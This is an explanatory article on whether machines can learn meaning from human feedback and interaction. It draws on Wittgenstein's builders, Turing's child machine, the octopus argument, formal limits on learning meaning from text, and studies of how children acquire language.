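# Learning language and meaning from human feedback and social interaction

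## The idea and the background it needs

People learn their first language by using it with other people, who answer, point, correct and sometimes fail to understand. Most artificial systems that use language instead learn patterns from a very large amount of text first, and people judge the quality of their output only afterwards. Researchers who study language learning from human feedback and social interaction ask whether interacting with people can teach a machine what they mean, and so make it useful to them. This research draws on philosophy, developmental psychology and machine learning.

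Even a single word can be hard to interpret. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagined a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls out one of these words, the assistant brings that stone. "Slab!" is unambiguous between them because the assistant has learned exactly one response to it. On an ordinary building site, the same shout could be an order to fetch a slab, a warning that one is about to fall, or the answer to a question about what is under the tarpaulin. Even as an order, it doesn't specify which slab to bring, where to put it, or that a cracked one won't do.

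Wittgenstein doubted that the builder who shouts "Slab!" is silently thinking a longer sentence, "Bring me a slab", and abbreviating it. The builder can want a slab without thinking any sentence other than the one he utters. The words "Five slabs" can be a report or an order, even in the same tone of voice, and the difference lies in the part the words play in what people are doing. Wittgenstein called the words together with the actions around them a "language-game".

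The intended meaning of an utterance is what the speaker wants a listener to understand or do. Context is everything besides the utterance that helps the listener work this out, including the scene, the people, and the earlier conversation. Communicative success means that the listener understood or did what the speaker intended. Here, a machine is useful when it does what the person meant, including what the person left unsaid. People usually leave a lot unsaid. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) points out that they speak ambiguously, omit knowledge they assume the listener has, and don't state their intentions clearly. This sense of "useful" is narrow because a person can mean something definite and still be wrong about what would help.

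### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a machine roughly as one teaches a child is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing also asked how to write a program that could play this game. Sixty people writing about a thousand digits of program a day each, which was Turing's own rate, might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Turing suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it.

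The education would use rewards and punishments. The machine's design would make it unlikely to repeat whatever shortly preceded a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward signal. Turing recognized that if the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A yes-or-no signal can at best halve the possibilities that remain, so *n* signals can single out one possibility among 2ⁿ. Twenty signals can distinguish about a million possibilities, far fewer than the possible texts of a poem. Turing's example was a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and who would be hit many times before finding the text.

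So Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to get the machine to obey orders in some language, and could then do much of the teaching through those orders. In one version, the machine has a built-in system of logic. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so, combines it with the stored principle that everything the teacher says is true, and derives an order that it is built to carry out. In another version, the machine gets the best sense organs money can buy, and the teacher teaches it English by pointing things out and naming them. Turing did not know whether to start with this or with something abstract like chess, and thought people should try both. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, convinced Turing by her example that a pupil who lacks some senses can still be educated, provided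 that teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Pointing at an object and naming it doesn't by itself teach a learner how to use the word. A pupil who has seen a slab and heard "slab" cannot yet know whether to fetch it, count it or keep clear of it. Wittgenstein imagined a community of builders whose children learn from a teacher who points at a stone and says a word. He argued that the same pointing with different training would have produced a quite different understanding, just as a lever is a brake lever only when it is attached to the rest of the brake.

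### Why machines learned from text instead

For a while, programmers wrote the meanings of words into their programs by hand. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, followed English commands about a simulated world of blocks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how hand-written rules tied "red" and "block" to features of the simulated objects, and how those rules were no help outside that world. The approach that won out started from the observation that words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words. For example, *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) notes that "apricot" and "pineapple" both appear near "boil" and "sugar", while "digital" and "information" appear near "data". A program can count these neighbours and give each word a list of numbers, so that similar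 words get similar lists. A system called word2vec learned shorter and better lists by guessing words from their neighbours, and from 2017 the transformer, a new design of neural network, extended the idea to whole sentences and documents. This method didn't need a patient teacher, as Turing's machine did, because it could learn from text people had already written, which was plentiful on the internet and easier for computers to handle than speech.

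### Language models, policies and rewards

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. People use the trained model to write and converse. A neural network can be thought of as a very large calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, already had more than 100 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Software cuts stored text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this token becomes more probable in that context and the others less. It does this over hundreds of billions of words. Put as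 a formula, training tries to make the sum of

−log p(actual next token | tokens before it)

as small as possible. Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to what the writer in fact wrote. After "I want a scoop of", to take Kennington's example, most of the probability should go to "ice cream", with perhaps a little left over for guacamole. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

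Nobody responds to the model during pretraining. The text may well record a conversation, but the model's predictions can't change how it went. The model also learns to predict a likely continuation, which may not be a useful reply. After pretraining alone, it may follow a question with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

Post-training covers the later stages, which change the model's behaviour with examples, judgements or rewards. Training on examples requires no new method, because people write the kind of replies they want and the model learns to predict them. Explaining rewards requires some terms from reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the policy is the model itself. A reward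 is a number that the model is trained to maximise. Reinforcement learning, which puts Turing's rule into mathematical form, consists of trying actions, receiving rewards, and shifting the policy towards the actions that earned more.

Suppose a learner who hears "Slab!" fetches a slab with probability 0.2, fetches a beam with probability 0.3 and stands still with probability 0.5. Fetching a slab earns a reward of 1, and the other two actions earn 0. The expected reward is the sum of each action's probability times its reward, which here is 0.2. If training raises the probability of fetching a slab to 0.9, the expected reward also rises to 0.9.

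In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer every time. A reward only grades what the learner did, so a learner that never fetches a slab never finds out that fetching one would have been rewarded. The usual practice of pretraining first therefore seems sensible, because pretraining already makes many reasonable replies likely and the rewards only have to select among them. Turing's limit on what rewards can convey still applies, but it matters much less than it would for a blank machine. A reward also teaches nothing beyond what it measures. If any slab earns the full point, the learner has no reason to avoid the cracked ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from a prediction of how people would judge a reply.

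### What "learning from interaction" can mean

An apprentice on a building site might learn what the builder means by "Slab!" in several ways. One is by taking part in a shared activity, working alongside the builder and seeing that the work continues when the right stone arrives and stops when the wrong one does. Another is by being judged, as when a foreman watches from a distance and marks each delivery good or bad. A third is through conversation, as when the apprentice clears up a misunderstanding by asking "The grey one?" before lifting anything.

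Learning from interaction can mean working with someone, asking questions or receiving ratings, and each gives the learner different information. Shared work provides a goal that both people are pursuing and evidence from the world about whether they have reached it. Asking a question resolves a particular doubt before a mistake does any harm. A rating conveys how someone judged the result, and that person may not care much about the work itself. People paid to compare two replies from a language model provide this last kind of information, usually with no part in the task that prompted the request. So evidence that children learn words through shared activity does not yet show that ratings will teach a model the same thing.

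It also matters when the interaction happens. One can write a language model's policy as

π(reply | conversation; parameters)

Interaction during training changes the model's parameters, and so its replies to everybody, whereas interaction during use changes only the conversation. If a customer tells a model "I meant the grey slabs by the gate", the next reply can take account of this because the model computes its probabilities from text that now includes those words. The parameters stay the same, so the next customer who asks about slabs gets no benefit. A model that has learned in training what people generally mean by a request can use the conversation to work out what a particular person means at that moment.

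Wittgenstein made a similar observation about pointing. In his imagined builders' language, people point to teach the words "this" and "there", and they also have to point when they use them. Once a pupil has learned "slab", the builders can use the word without pointing, but even a fully trained pupil needs to see where the speaker is pointing to know which place "there" refers to.

Two common arrangements are close to the boundary between use and training. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) concerns personal agents that compress a conversation into stored memory and retrieve it in a later session. This still counts as use, however long the memory lasts, because the model's parameters do not change. A company may also save its users' conversations and train its next model on them, so the same exchange is part of use first and training later.

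### Two senses of "grounding"

The literature uses "grounding" for two different things. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) discusses both "visual" grounding, in which a system connects words to what is in an image, and "conversational" grounding, which is achieved through dialogue.

World grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they concern. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone, since each entry leads only to more characters and never to the things they stand for. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and researchers disagree about whether the problem also applies to language models.

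Common ground is what the participants in a conversation know they share, and it builds up as they talk. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses "grounding" for the process that adds to it, in which people establish that they have understood one another well enough for their current purposes. Two people can know the same fact without it being common ground. If the builder and the assistant have each noticed separately that the top slab is cracked, the builder still can't safely ask for "the good one" without knowing that the assistant has noticed too.

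Either kind of grounding can exist without the other. A robot with excellent cameras could identify every slab on the site and have no record of agreeing with the builder, an hour ago, to use the grey ones. Two people on the telephone can reach a good understanding about a delivery that neither of them has seen. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) argues that research on language processing has mostly used the term to mean linking words to images, databases or surrounding text, and that the cognitive scientists' sense, building common ground, includes this and requires more. Coelho Mollo and Millière list the two separately among five senses of grounding, which is the safer usage when a machine may have one and lack the other.

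They acknowledge that the two are connected. Speakers can attach the same word to different things without noticing, and they need to do some work in conversation to agree on what it refers to. Sometimes a single exchange both connects a word to a thing and establishes a shared use of it. In an example from Kennington, someone points to a flower and says that it is a dahlia. The listener learns the word and what the flower looks like, and from then on either of them can say "dahlia" and expect the other to understand.

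## What text alone leaves out

During pretraining, a language model receives what people wrote but not the situations in which they wrote it. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that no amount of such training could teach a model what language means.

### The octopus argument

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding patterns, and after listening for long enough it can predict how B will answer. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

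The octopus, posing as B, handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus can produce a suitable compliment, but it couldn't pick a coconut out of a heap of objects. Later a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and a reply that merely sounds like B won't help.

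Bender and Koller define form as whatever one can observe of language itself, such as marks, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. A learner trained on text observes only forms, and they argue that forms alone don't reveal which outside things they go with. If all of this is true, the learner cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets. The weakest premise is that forms alone don't reveal what they go with.

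The prediction that the octopus would give itself away now looks wrong. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that people can now have long and coherent conversations with the leading models. But those models have learned from human judgements, and often from images, as well as from text, so their success doesn't settle what text alone can teach. Fluent conversation also doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller allowed that the octopus could be very skilled at imitation. A 2025 work by Bender and Hanna, quoted in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), still describes the models as manipulating form without understanding or communicative intent.

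### What assertions in text reveal

Text contains some clues to what its expressions stand for. Programmers often store tests alongside their code, and a test may set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Someone who read enough of these tests could start to work out what the symbols do without running a program, because programmers mostly assert things they expect to be true. Similarly, a reader can learn from the English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that two descriptions refer to the same animal.

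Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues. In their setup, the learner can ask an oracle, which always answers correctly, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. It succeeds if a second program, which can't consult the oracle, can tell from these representations whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the meaning of the language.

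The learner can always succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has this property because 2+6 is 8 in any calculation. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, ask the oracle whether each has the same value as the target expression, and store the position of the first match. "2+2" and "4" then get the same position, and two expressions are equal exactly when their positions match.

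Variables in a program and pronouns in English don't have this property, and without it the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number *m*. Each program contains a visible number *n* and checks whether *n* is less than *m*. The learner has to work out when this check is equivalent to "True". Suppose it has asked about every *n* up to 1,000 and the oracle has answered "equivalent" each time. Then *m* could be 1,001 or infinite. Both values fit all the answers, but they give different results when *n* is 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some pair of languages will fit all the answers and still differ at some larger *n*.

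The learner in this proof fails because it lacks a fact that the oracle can never fully disclose, not because it is unintelligent. Merrill and colleagues compare the hidden number to a cryptographic key. But the result is narrow: it proves nothing about natural languages, allows the learner no mistakes, and concerns single utterances, where a speaker of English would usually have a dialogue. It also depends on *n* having no upper limit. If *n* can't exceed a million, about twenty questions are enough to find it, as with Turing's yes-or-no signals.

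In practice, though, language models do have difficulty with context-dependence. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), researchers trained language models only on expressions from an artificial logical language. When every expression had the same value in every context, the models could consistently evaluate and compare expressions. When the researchers removed this property and changed nothing else, the models did substantially worse.

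### Meaning as relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object to the argument for a different reason. They read it as assuming that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to, and they think this is wrong even for people. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion even though none exists. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to a particular kind of object. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large packages, and they would still be stamps because people would pay for them and attach them to things they wanted delivered.

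According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letter and delivery. A model that has learned these relations has learned part of the meaning. It can learn them from text because human concepts helped produce the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement.

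They cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, meaning which colours are close to which. Later evidence is more direct. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews a study by Schnaus and colleagues, who compared how a vision model arranges images with how a language model arranges words. Using only these arrangements and no image labels, they assigned images to the right one of ten categories 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In a study by Aho and colleagues, a simulated learner that knew 21 word–image pairs matched two new words to two new images correctly about 80% of the time. With 83 known pairs, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

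These results contradict the premise that linguistic forms carry no information about what they refer to. They also suggest that pointing out what a few words refer to can help a learner with many others, because each word connected to the world helps to narrow down the meanings of related words. Ramidi and Scharp warn that the shared structure may reflect the human circumstances in which all the data arose rather than anything universal about meaning, though this would hardly matter for a system that only has to understand people.

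Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they treat appearance as one of many parts of a concept. People can also have gaps of this kind. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) mention that people born blind learn from language what animals look like, and that their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but not on colour.

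Some philosophers reject the reply altogether. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that conceptual role theory best suits logical words such as "and", which can be explained by giving rules of inference. It maintains that even "and" has no meaning when a model produces it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus story is most persuasive to someone who already thinks that representations can connect to the world only through causal or informational contact. Whether a model's words refer to things therefore depends partly on one's theory of reference.

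Conceptual roles help less with Bender and Koller's other concern, which is what the speaker intends. Piantadosi and Hill themselves list the goals and desires behind people's words among the things models still don't capture well enough. A builder's assistant can know everything about how "slab" relates to "stone", "beam" and "wall" and still not know which slab the builder wants.

### A ceiling on what an utterance can convey

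Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, quantify this gap. In their setup, *M* is the meaning the speaker intends, *U* is the utterance, and *C* is the context, which influences both what the speaker wants to convey and how the speaker puts it. A listener who shares the context combines it with the utterance to infer the meaning. Cheng and Cotterell ask how well a listener can infer the meaning from the utterance alone.

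Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains when the listener knows both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. I(M;C|U) is the uncertainty that the context removes once the listener has heard the utterance. If the assumption holds, this second term accounts for nearly all the uncertainty that the words leave.

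Suppose a program guesses the meaning from the utterance and is right with probability *p*. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates *p* to the remaining uncertainty. To see how it works, imagine resolving the uncertainty in two steps. Finding out whether the guess was right takes at most H₂(p) bits, where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the guess was right, there is nothing more to find out. If it was wrong, the true meaning is one of the remaining |M| − 1 possibilities, where |M| is the number of possible meanings, and finding out which one takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. So

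H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1)

When there are more than two possible meanings, one can rearrange this into a ceiling on accuracy:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

Since *p* appears on both sides, the largest value that fits has to be found numerically. A language model first turns the utterance into internal activations, but processing an utterance can't add information about the speaker that the utterance didn't contain. The same upper limit therefore applies to a model of any size, trained on any amount of data.

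For example, suppose a builder needs a grey slab, a white slab, a grey beam or a white beam equally often, but only shouts "Slab!" or "Beam!" An assistant nearby can see which colour the builder needs. Before the shout, there are two bits of uncertainty. The word removes one, so H(M|U) = 1, and seeing the colour needed removes the other, so H(M|U,C) = 0 and I(M;C|U) = 1. Someone who hears only the word, over a radio, has to guess the colour and will be right 50% of the time.

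For this case the ceiling is about 81%, the largest *p* for which H₂(p) + 1.585(1 − p) is at least 1. The bound is valid but loose, because Fano's inequality depends only on how much uncertainty there is, not on how it is distributed. A listener who thought one meaning 81% likely and divided the rest equally among the other three would also have one bit of uncertainty, and could be right 81% of the time by choosing the most likely meaning.

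### How close models come to the ceiling

If the proof is right and the researchers estimate its terms correctly, no experiment will find accuracy above the ceiling. Experiments are more useful for showing how much of the meaning real utterances leave undetermined. Cheng and Cotterell began with artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen words. Ten of the words each named one meaning in every context. The other five gave no information about the meaning alone but identified it exactly when combined with the context. The researchers varied how often speakers used these context-dependent words across six languages, and trained small neural networks to guess the meaning from the word alone. Accuracy rose as the words became more informative and never exceeded the ceiling. The same happened with languages whose meanings were points in a square, where a guess counted as correct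 if it was close enough.

For natural language, Cheng and Cotterell used Mandarin, whose speakers can leave out a pronoun when the context makes it obvious. After dinner, someone may ask a companion the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" to mean "Do you have chewing gum?" They took 904,996 utterances from television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either spoken or dropped. Speakers had dropped it in 20.3% of cases. The task was to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker intended. They tested six models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, three trained only on text and three that also process images. They left the models unchanged and trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the models' internal activations, using a random sample of 50,000 utterances.

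The simplest strategy is to copy the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guess "I". This was right 85% of the time, so it recovered only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns. No model exceeded the ceiling of about 93%, and none did much better than the simple strategy, whether or not it had learned from images.

The 93% ceiling may not strictly limit a model that reads every word. Cheng and Cotterell count thirteen possible forms, the twelve pronouns and the gap. If the ceiling comes from these forms alone, it ignores the rest of the sentence, which could contain clues. The more informative finding is that the models did read every word and gained little from it. The scene on the screen, which they did not have, probably settles most of these cases.

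The other natural test used a reference game. In data that Monroe and colleagues published in 2017, a speaker and a listener saw the same three colour chips, and the speaker described one for the listener to pick out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and trained networks to locate the colour from the description alone. "Darkish red" may be enough to pick out one of three chips, but it covers a range of colours. A guess counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target in a colour space where each of three coordinates runs from 0 to 1. The ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and every model scored below it.

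This 70% is an estimate, not a proved limit. Fano's inequality needs a finite number of possible meanings, so Cheng and Cotterell spread reference points through the colour space, at least 0.4 apart, and assigned each colour to the nearest one. Their proof assumes that a guess within 0.2 of the true colour always has the same nearest point. This is true if the colour is itself a reference point, but if it lies almost midway between two points, a guess within 0.2 can be nearer to the other one. They also had to estimate the uncertainty from a trained classifier's errors, because speakers rarely repeat a description often enough to calculate it from counts. A poor classifier makes the uncertainty look larger, and the ceiling lower, than they really are.

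### What feedback in training cannot supply

The theorem limits any listener who has only the utterance, including a person who learned the language by talking with other people, so despite its title it is not really about learning from text. The human assistant on the other end of the radio has the same 50% chance of choosing the right slab as a machine. The theorem therefore doesn't vindicate the octopus argument, which says that someone who grew up on land would have learned something the octopus could not.

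This limit also applies to models trained with human feedback. Two of the six models that Cheng and Cotterell tested had been further trained to follow instructions. Feedback can teach a model which meanings are common, which brings its guesses closer to the best possible ones. But the model still needs context during use to identify which colour this builder needs today, because the word doesn't contain that information.

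The theorem covers a single utterance without its context, not a conversation with several turns, so it also doesn't show that a deployed model must misunderstand people. A model in use normally receives the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context. The same inequality applies if *U* stands for the model's whole input. The uncertainty is then whatever that input leaves open, and adding relevant information reduces it. In the builder's case, the assistant could ask "Grey or white?" and the answer would supply the missing bit.

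Cheng and Cotterell also assume that speaker and listener share the same context, which they often don't. They test only whether someone can recover the meaning from a model's activations, which doesn't show that the model uses it. They test only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and expect that larger ones might come closer to the ceiling.

### Whether missing interaction is a permanent limit

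Several researchers who commented on Futrell and Mahowald's article about what language models can teach linguistics objected that the models learn without the social contact and practical goals that people have when they use language. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald agree that there is something wrong with learning only from which words occur together. But they think this problem comes from how people have trained models so far and is not a strict limit on what models can learn. They call the view that it is a strict limit the "As Good As It Gets Assumption".

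Futrell and Mahowald's example of the mistake is a 1980s dispute about a neural network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. In 1988 Pinker and Prince devoted much of their criticism to its "Wickelphones", an odd way of encoding the sounds of words. The criticism was right, and many saw the problem as a basic flaw in the whole approach, but later networks encoded language differently. Futrell and Mahowald expect interaction to be added in a similar way, through human feedback, communication between models, and tasks that connect language to the world.

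*Large language models have learned to use language* notes that models are poor conversation partners straight after pretraining, even though they have learned a great deal about language and the world. The public took little interest in GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, a version with further training. This shows that later training can make a model much better at using what it has already learned. It is weaker evidence that interaction teaches meanings the text left out, since most of the knowledge was there before the further training.

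Futrell and Mahowald make a good case that models need not be limited to pretraining on text. However, no training regime can increase how much an utterance conveys on its own. Some of the settings they hope for would help in another way, by giving the model more than the utterance. They mention AI agents that help a user write working code. An agent that can open the user's files and read the error message is far more likely to know what "fix the bug" means than an equally well-trained model that sees only those three words.

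## What children gain from other people when they learn to talk

People normally interpret an utterance by combining its words with the context. An infant doesn't know any words yet, so has to start from the context alone. In *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions*, Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) use two terms from the psychologist Michael Tomasello to explain how a child could learn a language from that starting point. Intention reading means working out what another person is trying to communicate. It relies on abilities such as sharing attention with them and following where they point. Pattern finding means noticing what different experiences have in common and generalizing from them.

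Suppose a child's stuffed bear disappears and a parent says "bear gone". The child guesses from the situation that the whole phrase means the bear has disappeared, without realizing that the phrase has parts. Later a ball disappears and the parent says "ball gone". By comparing the two, the child can infer that "bear" refers to the bear, "ball" refers to the ball, and "X gone" means that X has disappeared. When the parent later asks for the bear by saying "gimme bear", the child recognizes "bear" and only has to guess the rest. The child can then understand "gimme ball" without ever having heard it.

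Children need guesses about meaning to find patterns in language, and those patterns narrow down the next guess. Some guesses will be wrong, and Beuls and Van Eecke think that children strengthen or abandon each guess depending on whether it works in later conversations.

The child in this example never has to speak, though, and could make the same guesses by watching a parent talk to an older sibling. Other people might therefore help in two different ways. They can talk about whatever the child is paying attention to, which makes the meaning easier to guess, and they can react to what the child says.

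### Live speech, recordings and timing

Infants gradually lose the ability to tell apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish, mostly between 6 and 12 months. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested whether a few hours of a foreign language could reverse this. They recruited 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking American homes and gave each twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. For half of the infants, native Mandarin speakers read books aloud and played with toys, while the other half had the same kind of sessions in English. Ten infants in the Mandarin group and eleven in the English group finished.

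The researchers then played a Mandarin syllable repeatedly, occasionally switching to another that differed only in its consonant. Infants who turned their heads at the switch got to see a mechanical toy. Guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%. The Mandarin group's score did not differ significantly from that of infants who had grown up hearing Mandarin in Taiwan.

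In a second experiment, 28 more infants completed the same number of sessions with recordings of the same Mandarin speakers, either on video or as sound only. They heard about 50,000 syllables on average, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions, but did no better than the infants who had heard only English.

The infants may have learned nothing from the recordings because they were bored. Observers rated their attention at 3.53 out of 5 with a live Mandarin speaker, 2.79 with video and 1.48 with sound only. Kuhl and colleagues note that the video group learned no more than the sound-only group despite paying more attention, but both groups may have paid too little attention to learn anything. The live speakers also used the infants' names and often looked at the toy or picture they were talking about, and the infants followed their gaze. The experiment shows that a live person helped, but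 it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

In Goldstein and Schwade (2008), *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, mothers of infants aged nine and a half months spoke either in response to their infant's babbling or at unrelated times. Some mothers used a long vowel and others used words. *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* reports that infants who got vowels in reply produced more fully voiced sounds, and infants who got words produced more consonant-vowel syllables, such as "ba". These infants adopted the general form of their mothers' speech without copying the particular sounds. Infants whose mothers spoke at unrelated times did not pick up these patterns. Since both groups heard similar speech from their own mothers, this is better evidence than the Mandarin study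 that responsiveness itself matters, at least for babbling.

The partner who responds to an infant may not need to be a person. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* reports an experiment in which a person or a toy car either responded to babies' babbling or acted on a random schedule. When the responses stopped, every group became more vocal, but the babies whose car had responded to them babbled the most. They evidently expected the car to respond, though this doesn't show that a car could teach them anything about language.

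Researchers have used video chat with older children to separate responsiveness from physical presence. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) taught invented verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. As *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the procedure, an experimenter performed an unfamiliar turning action, for example, while saying "I'm meeping this toy". Some toddlers saw this in person or over video chat, after the experimenter had addressed them by name and played with them. Others watched a recording of the experimenter's video chat with a different child. The toddlers then saw two clips side by side and heard "Where is meeping?" Only those taught in person or over video chat had learned the verbs, so the screen itself did not prevent learning.

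*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018), a larger study with conflicting results, tested 176 toddlers with a speaker who was either in the room or on video, and who either engaged with them or only smiled at scripted times. Troseth and colleagues concluded that a responsive speaker on a screen was not sufficient for toddlers to learn a new word. Their toddlers had to use the speaker's social cues to work out which meaning was intended, whereas Roseberry and colleagues' experimenter acted out each verb while saying it. That difference might explain why the results conflict.

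Some of the evidence from adults concerns grammar. *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) summarizes three experiments with artificial languages that Frinsel and colleagues published in 2024. Participants needed feedback to learn structures such as the choice between "Mary gave the book to John" and "Mary gave John the book". Feedback on both correct and incorrect answers helped, even when participants received it only some of the time. In an earlier version of the task, described in *The Picture Guessing Game* (Frinsel, Trecca and Christiansen), people guessed which scene was the right one. A computer can mark guesses like these, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the value of feedback than for the value of company. Unlike infants, the participants also already spoke at least one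 language.

### From corrections to puzzled looks

Parents rarely tell children whether their sentences are right or wrong, but they react in many other ways. Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2021), in *Modeling the Interaction Between Perception-Based and Production-Based Learning*, distinguish corrective feedback from what they call communicative feedback. Corrective feedback gives the child the right form, as when a child says "he goed home" and a parent replies "yes, he went home". Communicative feedback is any sign of whether the child's attempt to communicate worked.

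A request for clarification is one of the more explicit signs that communication has failed. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives an example in which a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk". The child adds the missing word without the caregiver supplying it. A listener can also reveal a failure without words, by looking puzzled, keeping a still face or handing over the wrong object. Listeners can show understanding by nodding, saying "okay", giving the child the right object or carrying on with the topic.

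Nikolaus and Fourtassi argue that these signs are probably more common than corrections and depend less on parenting style, income or culture. To correct an error, a parent has to notice it and decide to deal with it, but anyone who fails to understand a child will usually show it without meaning to teach anything. The child also has a reason to care about these signs, because a child who asks for milk and gets juice wants to be understood the next time. If the parent has already fetched the milk, a correction makes no difference to whether the child gets it.

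These signs don't identify the mistake. A caregiver may say "Hm?" because the child left out a word or mispronounced one, or because the room is noisy. This ambiguity, called the credit-assignment problem, became one of the main objections to the idea that children learn grammar from feedback.

### The dispute over negative evidence

Early twentieth-century behaviourists thought feedback was central to learning language. This view lost support after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959. In 1970, Brown and Hanlon found that parents seldom explicitly correct their children's grammar. Children therefore seemed to lack negative evidence, which is information that a sentence is not possible in their language.

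The two word orders in Frinsel and colleagues' experiments illustrate why that would be a problem. A child who hears both orders with "give", "tell" and "show" might conclude that every such verb allows both, and say "Mary explained John the problem". Hearing adults say "Mary explained the problem to John" wouldn't correct the child, whose rule allows that sentence too. If the child hears only correct sentences, no single one of them contradicts a rule that is too general. Yet children eventually stop making such mistakes, and many linguists concluded that children must have an inborn capacity, often called universal grammar, that limits which rules they consider.

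One reply is that a sentence's absence can be informative. A child who has heard "explain" hundreds of times, but never in the second order, has some reason to doubt that this order is possible. Pretraining uses the same kind of information, because each adjustment makes the words that did not come next less probable. Nobody corrects a model's grammar during pretraining, but as Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues point out, large language models consistently write grammatical sentences without built-in constraints specific to language. So corrections are not logically necessary. Children might still need them, because they hear only millions of words, while Llama 3, for example, learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. However, smaller networks trained on speech to children have also acquired some syntax, so the argument doesn't rest entirely on huge amounts of text.

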